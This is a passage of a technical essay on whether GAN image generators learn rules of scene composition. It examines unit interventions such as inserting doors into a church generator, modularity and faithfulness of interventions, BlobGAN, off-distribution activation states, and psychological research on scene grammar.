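Removing objects can also leave traces. When a user of the Studio tried to erase all the chairs from a photograph, distorted shapes resembling chair legs remained. Bau and colleagues attribute such remnants to incomplete disentanglement, meaning that the features for one object are still mixed with those for others.

### Watermarks

A comparison of two ways to remove text shows how this mixing limits control. The StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes puts text over its images because some of its training photographs had stock-photo watermarks. In the rewriting study, Bau and his co-authors marked the text in ten generated images and found the 60 units that correlated most strongly with it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images under four conditions.

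| Change to the generator | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one weight edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing twice as many units removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit removed all the text and changed little else. It did better than zeroing units, even though its target was a picture from which zeroing 30 units had removed a watermark.

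The likely reason is that a weight edit can act on a combination of units. Suppose two units have the values 1 and 1 for text, and 2 and 1 for brick. Zeroing either unit would also change the brick. But twice the second value minus the first is 1 for text and 0 for brick, so an edit that depends on this combination can change the text without changing the brick.

The counts alone are modest evidence, since four watermarks in 1,000 pictures is only slightly more than none. A better argument for the edit is that it left the churches intact, but this was shown in example pictures and not measured. The experiment also tested removal, and a method that erases text cleanly could still fail to add a door in an unsuitable place.

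### Which combinations can occur

*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) gives a more exact account of when an intervention should work. It treats a generator as a causal chain in which the latent vector determines the internal variables, and these determine the image. An intervention replaces some internal variables and lets the rest of the chain run. It is faithful if the unaltered generator could have made every resulting image. An unfaithful intervention may produce a flawed picture or a good picture of something new.

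To see when faithfulness is guaranteed, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all layer4 states that the generator can reach by itself. Let $\mathcal{R}_U$ be the values that a group of units $U$ takes in those states, and $\mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}}$ the values that all the other units take. The group is modular if

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_U \times \mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}} .$$

The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all pairings of a value from $\mathcal{R}_U$ with a value from $\mathcal{R}_{\overline{U}}$. A modular group can therefore take any of its usual values alongside any usual values of the rest of the layer, and still leave the layer in a state the generator could have reached.

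Reduce the church generator to two variables. The door units are on or off, and the surroundings are wall or sky.

| Door units | Surroundings | Does the unaltered generator reach this state? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Wall | Yes |
| On | Wall | Yes |
| Off | Sky | Yes |
| On | Sky | No |

The door units can be on or off, and the surroundings can be wall or sky, which makes four pairings. Only three occur in training, so the door units aren't modular. Switching them off is always safe in this example because both "off" pairings occur. Switching them on is safe on a wall, but in the sky it creates a pairing that the later layers were never trained on.

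In conference rooms, the problem may arise when removing objects rather than inserting them. If every conference room has chairs, turning off the chair units puts the generator in a new state.

Faithfulness, however, depends on the final image. When someone forces the door units on in the sky and the picture still shows plain sky, the result may be very close to an image the generator could have made. The intervention is then roughly faithful, even though the layer4 state is unnatural. A user who wants a door in the sky is asking for an unfaithful intervention, but the later layers mostly produce an ordinary picture instead.

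Taken literally, the definitions are too strict for real generators. The church generator computes 32,768 numbers at layer4 from a latent vector of 512. The states it can reach therefore form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a 32,768-dimensional space, and overwriting twenty numbers with constants will almost never produce a state exactly on that surface. Even an edit that adds a convincing door to a wall would probably fail the exact test. A more useful test is how far an intervention moves the layer from its normal states, and whether the later layers are sensitive to the difference.

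Besserve and colleagues also prove that a group of variables is modular if it shares no latent inputs with the other variables. This result does not apply to the church generator, because its first layer mixes the whole latent vector into every unit, so the units for doors and for sky all depend on the same 512 numbers.

### Mixing two pictures

Besserve and colleagues look for modular groups without using object labels. For each channel (their word for a unit), they measure which parts of the image change when the channel takes its values from another picture, then group channels that affect similar areas. In a simple face generator, three groups gave the most stable result, which corresponded roughly to the face, the hair and the background.

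The researchers then make hybrids of two images, each generated from a different latent vector. They copy one group of channels from the second run into the first before running the remaining layers. The copied values come from a generated image, so they are already consistent with one another.

The most striking hybrids come from BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories. Crossing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree in one case, and in another a toy with a teddy's texture and a koala's colouring in a wood-textured room. Crossing an ostrich with a cockerel changed the background but left the bird much the same. This procedure differs from door insertion in almost every respect.

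| | Door insertion | BigGAN hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Layers altered | Layer4 only | Two successive layers |
| Units altered | 20 door units | A group of channels |
| Area altered | One cell | The whole grid |
| New values | The same constants every time | Values from a second picture |

Altering two successive layers worked better than altering one. This was also true in a high-quality face generator, where the researchers suggest that the larger number of layers made a change to just one too weak to notice. BigGAN's design may also weaken changes. Each block of layers receives the latent vector and the class label directly, and a shortcut carries features past the block, so information about the original picture re-enters after a change.

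The church generator has no such shortcuts, but its door signal can still be lost when layer5 mixes it with other signals. Forcing door-related units on in both layer4 and layer5 would test whether doors fail to appear in the sky because forcing units in one layer isn't enough.

The teddy bear is weaker evidence against context constraints than it looks, because a real teddy bear can sit in a tree, and Besserve and colleagues show selected examples without counting how many attempts gave a sensible result. Their method also offers less control over position. It replaces a channel across the whole picture, so a user can request the second picture's background but can't choose which branch to put a bear on.

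### Objects with movable positions

Another approach is to design the generator for this kind of control from the start. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) first converts the latent vector into a short list of "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse with a centre, size, shape and angle, plus a set of features that determine what appears there. The network places the blobs on a 16 by 16 grid in a fixed depth order, and a decoder based on StyleGAN2 turns the grid into an image.

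A blob's opacity at a location is $\sigma(s - d)$, where $s$ sets the blob's size, $d$ is the squared distance from its centre, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $s = 2$, the opacity is 0.88 at the centre and 0.12 where $d = 4$. With $s = -10$, it is close to zero everywhere, which removes the blob. The user moves an object by changing the two coordinates of its blob's centre.

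Training used no object labels, yet individual blobs came to represent beds, windows or lamps. Epstein and colleagues shifted the blobs slightly at random during training, by up to about ten pixels, so that the decoder could not rely on exact positions. The generator can remove the bed from a bedroom, even though its training photographs show rooms with beds, and it can draw a room with two ceiling fans. By contrast, chairs remained in conference rooms after unit ablation, but the objects and the networks both differ, so the blob design may not fully explain the different results.

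Context still matters in this generator. Epstein and colleagues took a property of one room, such as the position and size of its bed, and imposed it on another. They either overrode the property in a random room or first searched for a latent vector whose room already nearly matched it. They scored realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better, and measured how well the object kept its place by how much its pixels overlapped before and after.

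| Object carried over | Distance, random room | Distance, matching room | Overlap, random room | Overlap, matching room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 10.88 | 7.12 | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Window | 6.41 | 4.75 | 17.4% | 27.2% |
| Painting | 6.31 | 4.58 | 7.7% | 13.0% |

Matching rooms gave more realistic pictures and kept the object in place more reliably. In random rooms, objects sometimes appeared, vanished or came out deformed. Epstein and colleagues also tried deleting random blobs during training, but this made the blobs less useful as controls. They think that because some scenes need certain objects, as kitchens usually need a refrigerator, the network spread each object over several blobs so that it would survive the deletions.

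### Interventions outside the normal range

Later research, mostly on language models, has examined what happens when an intervention puts a network into a state it doesn't normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) start with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

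Swapping coordinates provably leads outside the normal region eventually, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such a box is a Cartesian product of intervals, so this result agrees with the modularity condition. In tests on real networks, three common kinds of intervention all produced states that differed measurably from normal ones.

Moving activations outside their normal region is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. One of their toy networks assigns an input to class A when a score is above zero. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to an example of class B raises its score from 0 to 0.5, so the network outputs A, as intended. But the entire 0.5 comes from a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class, so the experiment gives a false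 picture of how the network normally recognises A.

An inserted door could arise in a similar way, through features that aren't involved when the generator produces a door without intervention. This would matter to a researcher studying how doors normally come about, but not to someone painting a picture, as long as the door looked right. Grant and colleagues also describe changes that have no effect in one context but alter the output in another, which is a reason to test a set of units in many scenes before assigning it to a button in an editing tool.

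*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result about steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a language model's internal numbers to change its behaviour. Under mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt would produce the same internal state as steering. Possible prompts are countable, so the states they produce are scattered points, and a steered state falls between them. A GAN generator's latent vector varies continuously, so its normal states form a surface, but a state created by forcing units on will usually miss that surface too. The theorem covers only exact matches, not how far a steered state is from the states prompts can produce or whether the difference affects the output.

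Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of an intervention depends on the path along which it moves a model's internal state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests language models on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the internal state in a straight line from one answer to another passed through unnatural states, while following the curve of normal states gave outputs closer to the model's usual ones. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports the same contrast for a model that predicts numbers from distributions with different means.

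Forcing twenty units to constant values can take the generator outside its normal states. To stay within them, one could instead search for a latent vector whose picture has a door in the chosen place and otherwise matches the original as closely as possible. The result would always be a picture that the unaltered generator can produce. The search might need to change very little else to add a door to a blank wall. If the generator never draws doors in the sky, the search could put one there only by replacing the sky with a building.

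## Whether the generator has learned rules of composition

The church generator has evidently learned something about where doors go. Three claims about what it has learned, each stronger than the last, all fit its ordinary pictures:

- Co-occurrence: the generator reproduces which objects appear together in photographs, and roughly where.
- Assembly: it computes objects separately and fits each one to its setting.
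- Prohibition: it holds a general rule that forbids certain placements, including placements of objects and backgrounds it has never met together.

The claims differ in what should happen when someone forces a door signal into the picture.

| If this is all that's true | Door signal on a wall | Door signal in the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Anything, including a spoiled picture | Anything |
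| Assembly | A door that suits the building, with the rest of the scene intact | Possibly a door, possibly not |
| Prohibition | A door | No door, and the same for any other object that needs support |

The doors that appear on walls are evidence that the generator assembles scenes rather than replaying stored photographs. A generator that replayed whole photographs would also satisfy the co-occurrence claim, but it might have no separate door signal to switch on. The failures to add doors in the sky and on trees are harder to interpret.

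### The case for a learned structure

On their project page, Bau and colleagues conclude only that the networks "have learned some aspects of composition". In 2020, Bau and colleagues went further, writing that the generator's computational structure prevents nonsensical output, and that its units reveal relationships the model "enforces between classes of objects". In his work on rewriting, Bau credits GANs with "a rich set of semantic and physical rules". *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) repeats the inference that, because a door can be added to a wall but not to the sky, the generation process must contain rules learned from data.

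Forcing the door units to the same values gives different results in different places. Nobody programmed that difference or labelled a door for the network, so training must have produced a computation in which the units' effect depends on context.

"Prevents" and "enforces" also suggest that training built this dependence because floating doors are wrong. Neither the insertions nor the edits that turned domes into trees and reversed the reflections in kitchens show this. Those edits changed other learned relations, but not the one that governs doors.

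### Buildings behind the trees

The strongest evidence that the generator assembles scenes from parts comes from removing objects. Bau and colleagues switched off twenty tree units in the church generator, which removed 53.3 per cent of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Other objects, such as buildings, did not change, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, walls and windows appeared.

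Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed more of the building than it needed for the finished picture. They think this strongly suggests that it has a structured model of the scene, not just a summary of visible pixels. A network that stored only visible patterns would not be expected to keep a window hidden behind a tree.

Alternatively, layers 5 to 15, which run after the tree units are set to zero, may continue the neighbouring wall into the gap. The window would then be new, not one that the generator had already represented behind the trees.

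The size of the tree could help decide between the two. A 32 by 32 pixel patch depends only on a block of 5 by 5 layer4 cells. Suppose a tree covers all 25 cells, an area of 160 by 160 pixels, and the middle patch still turns into masonry after a researcher sets the tree units to zero. Then the cells under the tree must already have contained the information that a building belongs there. That information might specify little more than the presence of a building, and the later layers might add an ordinary window. The researcher could also check whether window units are already active under trees in unaltered pictures.

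Bau and colleagues showed examples of revealed buildings but did not count them. The 53.3 per cent measures only how much tree disappeared, not what replaced it. Relabelling the pixels that stopped being tree with the segmentation model would show how many became building and how many became sky or grass, which are less surprising.

Whichever explanation is right, removing a tree from in front of a church has little bearing on whether the generator prevents certain arrangements, because the scene is ordinary with or without the tree.

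### A missing response is not a prohibition

On the deflationary reading of the door experiment, the later layers fail to draw a door in the sky because they were never trained on that input, not because they learned a rule against it. During training, the discriminator receives real photographs and generated pictures, and every generated picture has the form $f(h(z))$, where $h$ is the generator up to layer4 and $f$ is the rest. If $h$ never produces a strong door signal in open sky, no training step rewards or penalises what $f$ would do with one, so $f$ may have no learned response to it.

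A small example shows how much training leaves open. Let $d$ be 1 when the door signal is on, and let $w$ be 1 for wall and 0 for sky. Two formulas for whether a door appears fit every case that occurs in training:

| Door signal | Place | Door in training | Formula $d$ | Formula $d \times w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Sky | Never occurs | 1 | 0 |

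The church generator behaves like $d \times w$. A network with the formula $d$ would have scored just as well in training, so the score can't explain why the generator ended up with $d \times w$. The dependence on wall features could be a side effect of, for example, normalisation or a door signal too weak to work without them.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "rule". The insertion experiments show that the generator has one if a rule is any condition that reliably holds in what a network computes. They don't establish whether the condition exists because training selected against violations, or whether it extends to new objects, either of which a stricter definition might require.

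Besserve and colleagues describe two results of an unfaithful intervention, a flawed picture and a picture of something new. A mostly undisturbed sky is neither, so a defender of the prohibition claim could say that an untrained response ought to look messier. This point is fair but weak, because the 492 ordinary sky values might outweigh the twenty unfamiliar ones.

Early in training, when the generator still made poor pictures, it could have put door-like shapes in the wrong places. The discriminator would have penalised these shapes, and the later layers may have learned to suppress them.

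Door units are also imprecise, even in a trained generator. If a unit marks as much area as the doors occupy and has an IoU of 0.2, two thirds of the area where it is active shows no door. Some of that area is only the edge of a coarse cell around a real door. But if some of it is sky, the later layers have already received door activity there during training and produced no door.

Both versions of the reply can be tested. Bau and colleagues saved copies of a bedroom generator during training and watched object units emerge. Researchers could do the same with a church generator and try to insert doors on walls and in the sky with each saved copy. If insertion in the sky worked at first and later stopped working, training probably removed an ability the network once had. If it failed in every copy where insertion on walls worked, the deflationary reading would gain support. For the finished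 generator, researchers could search many unaltered pictures for sky cells in which all twenty door units are high. Finding many would mean that the forced state is less unusual for the generator than it seems.

### Combinations absent from training

The deflationary reading is most persuasive if GANs generally can't handle combinations they haven't seen. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested this by training GANs and variational autoencoders (image generators that learn by compressing and reconstructing pictures) on artificial pictures, so they knew exactly which combinations the training set contained.

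One set of pictures showed a single coloured disc, or "pie". The disc had five possible sizes, nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, and five proportions of red, which makes 2,025 combinations. The researchers trained on between 10 and 400 of them. Another set showed three handwritten digits side by side. Between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers appeared in training.

The researchers then compared the combinations in the generated pictures with those in the training set. Recall is the share of training combinations that the generator reproduces, and precision is the share of the generator's combinations that also appear in the training set. If a generator trained on 100 combinations produces 98 of them and 98 new ones, its recall is 98 per cent and its precision is 50 per cent. To exclude noise, a combination counts only if it appears at least a tenth as often as an average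 training combination. With 100 training combinations, that is at least one picture in a thousand.

Recall was very high throughout, and precision depended on the number of different combinations in the training set. The generators memorised 10 to 20 combinations almost exactly, but produced a significant number of new ones when trained on around 80 to 100. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of training pictures made no difference.

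The same study contains a closer parallel to the door constraint. Zhao and colleagues made scenes with two solid objects and restricted one pair of shapes to a few colours. In a design with 16 combinations of shape and colour, a torus and a cone always appeared in blue and red. The trained generator only occasionally used other colours for this pair. In a design with 81 combinations, a cone and a cylinder could be red and blue or blue and green. The generator gave this pair all the colours almost evenly, although the training set had no exceptions to the restriction.

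A GAN doesn't automatically rule out a combination that is absent from its training data. Zhao and colleagues consider this a possible drawback because some absences are meaningful, such as the absence of black swans. Church photographs surely contain more than 100 arrangements of objects and backgrounds. If the pattern carried over, the church generator might be expected to place doors against new backgrounds, and its failure to place them in the sky would need a more specific explanation than a lack of training examples.

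Zhao and colleagues' finding may not carry over to door insertion. In their artificial pictures, new combinations arose from ordinary latent vectors, with every layer working as usual, while inserting a door overrides part of one layer. Shape and colour are also easier to separate than an object and its support. The discs appeared in new combinations of position, size and colour, but always on a blank background. Zhao and colleagues thus refute the broad claim that GANs can't go beyond their training combinations, but they don't show what a GAN should do with a door inserted in the sky.

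*Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (2020) cites the study as showing that GANs and variational autoencoders cannot generate unseen combinations. This is roughly true for the study's small training sets but not for its varied ones.

*Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction* (2021) reports a test on photographs of faces. It used an energy-based model, which scores images and draws samples that score well. The researchers withheld 11 pairs of attributes, such as a beard with brown hair, from training. Each withheld pair appeared in less than 1 per cent of samples, so the pairs were rare but possible. How rare a pair is depends partly on how common each attribute is. If a tenth of faces had one attribute and a tenth had the other, the two would occur together by chance in only 1 per cent of faces.

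An experiment with artificial scenes would distinguish a learned rule against placing an object somewhere from a lack of training examples. Suppose researchers trained a GAN on scenes in which every object rests on a ledge, and left out a few pairings, such as a cube on a green ledge. Both a cube on a green ledge and a cube in mid-air would be missing from training, but only the second would break the rule that objects need support. A generator that has learned this rule should draw a cube inserted on the green ledge but not one inserted in mid-air, while a generator that cannot draw any unfamiliar combination should draw neither.

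### Recombining parts of churches

Real scenes have no such clean list of combinations, but researchers can still study how freely a generator recombines their parts. Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs*, did this without intervening on the generator's internal units. They kept the generator fixed and trained a second network, a regressor, to predict the latent vector from an image. During training, they hid random parts of the image so that the regressor learned to work from incomplete scenes.

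They then cut the sky, building, trees and foreground from different church pictures and stacked them into a collage with visible seams and holes. The regressor, which had not been trained on collages, mapped the collage to a latent vector, and the generator generated a new picture from that vector. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs (lower is better).

| Generator | Its own pictures | Raw collages | Redrawn collages |
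|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, churches | 8.01 | 21.20 | 9.40 |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 3.90 | 15.66 | 6.09 |
| Progressive GAN, living rooms | 13.17 | 72.82 | 14.90 |

Redrawing brought the collages most of the way back to the generator's usual quality, but the results did not match the collages exactly. For the Progressive GAN trained on churches, the average pixel difference between collage and result was 0.26. The regressor's error on ordinary pictures with hidden parts was already 0.19, so much of the mismatch probably does not come from combining parts.

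Chai and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent vector already represents a scene in parts. The result fits the assembly claim, since one latent vector can specify a sky like one picture's and a building like another's. It doesn't test the prohibition claim, because no part was moved somewhere unusual, such as a door into the sky. Every part kept its usual position, and the layers always ran from sky at the back to foreground at the front.

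The method is also relevant to the buildings that appear behind removed trees. When Chai and colleagues hid part of a scene, the generator filled it in plausibly, and the result depended on how much of the surroundings they left visible. The generator can therefore produce a believable wall from context, without an original wall hidden behind the trees. The comparison is imperfect because the regressor produces a latent vector for the whole scene, whereas when trees are removed, only the layers after layer4 can adapt.

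Changing one part of a generated object sometimes changed other parts too. In a car generator, changing the colour of a rear door changed the whole body of the car, while changing a tyre had only a local effect. For faces, Chai and colleagues replaced one feature at a time with 20 alternatives, repeated this 100 times, and measured how much the rest of the picture varied. In a Progressive GAN, the variation was 0.030 for a new nose and 0.170 for new hair. One would expect such links, which vary in strength rather than acting as a ban, from a generator that computes parts and adjusts them to one another.

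### What people expect of a scene

Psychologists have a more developed account of what makes a placement wrong. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations between an object and its setting distinguish a proper scene from a jumble of objects. They illustrated each relation with a misplaced fire hydrant, and we can use these examples to check which relations the door experiment covers.

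| Relation | Violation | Covered by door insertion? |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The hydrant floats in the air | Yes, in open sky |
| Position | It stands on top of a mailbox in a street | Yes, in the sky and on trees |
| Probability | It is in a kitchen | No, since doors belong in church scenes |
| Size | It is larger than a building | No |
| Interposition | The background passes through it | No |

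Biederman and colleagues use "probability" for whether an object suits the scene as a whole, so the experiment does not test it, even though a door is unlikely in a patch of sky. A test would require an object foreign to churches, such as a bed. A generator trained only on churches probably has no units for beds, but one trained on several kinds of scene might.

A door inserted in the sky has no supporting wall and is also in an unusual position, so its failure to appear doesn't show which of the two matters. A door high on a blank tower would have masonry around it but still be in an unusual position. Researchers could separate the two factors with the existing measurements by dividing the building cells into ground-level walls and upper walls.

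Biederman and colleagues showed people scenes for 150 milliseconds and asked whether a named object was at a marked place. People were slower and less accurate when the object broke any relation except interposition, and they generally did worse when it broke more relations. A hydrant on a mailbox was as disruptive as one in a kitchen. People therefore pick up detailed relations between objects at a glance, as well as the general type of scene. The door constraint is somewhat similar in its detail, since the outcome varies from cell to cell even though all the pictures are of churches, where doors are common.

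Later work calls such expectations a "scene grammar". *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder* explains the term by comparing groups of objects to phrases in a sentence. Each group has an anchor, a large fixed object such as an oven, which predicts where smaller objects such as pots will be. Similarly, a wall helps predict where a door will be.

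*Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization* (Kallmayer and Võ, 2024) studied anchors in pictures from Progressive GANs, using 150 generated and 150 real pictures of five kinds of room. In the first study, 50 people judged whether each picture was real. After 50 milliseconds they scored 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After half a second they scored 0.92.

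Pictures with objects that often serve as anchors seemed more real at both durations. Anchors also predicted higher realism ratings for the generated pictures, though the effect was small. In the second study, 44 people named the type of room. Diagnostic objects, which are typical of one kind of room, helped them do this, but anchors made no difference. This agrees with *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* (Wiesmann and Võ, 2023), which asked people to identify scenes from a single cut-out object. How good an anchor the object was had no significant additional effect after accounting for how diagnostic it was.

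These studies provide more evidence about viewers than about generators. Kallmayer and Võ scored each picture by the objects it contained, not by whether they were in the right places. They did not add or remove anchors, so something else about the pictures with anchors could have made them look real. They also left doors, windows, walls and floors out of the object scores, so the scores do not cover the relation that the church experiment tests.

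Research on people also suggests what evidence for a general rule would look like. In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, people searched a rapid stream of pictures for one target, such as a phone in a basket. They mistook a knife in a cup for the target more often than they did a marker resting on a garbage can. The knife and cup were different objects from the phone and basket, but one was still inside the other. These mistakes suggest that people represent containment separately from the objects involved.

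The door experiment tested only one kind of object, so it offers no comparable result. The church generator also has units for trees, domes and towers, and researchers could activate each set in open sky. If none of these objects appeared, a shared rule about support would be more plausible, though each object might still have its own constraint. Researchers could then look for a change to the weights that lets doors appear in the sky and test whether it also lets domes and towers appear there, as it should if they all share one rule.
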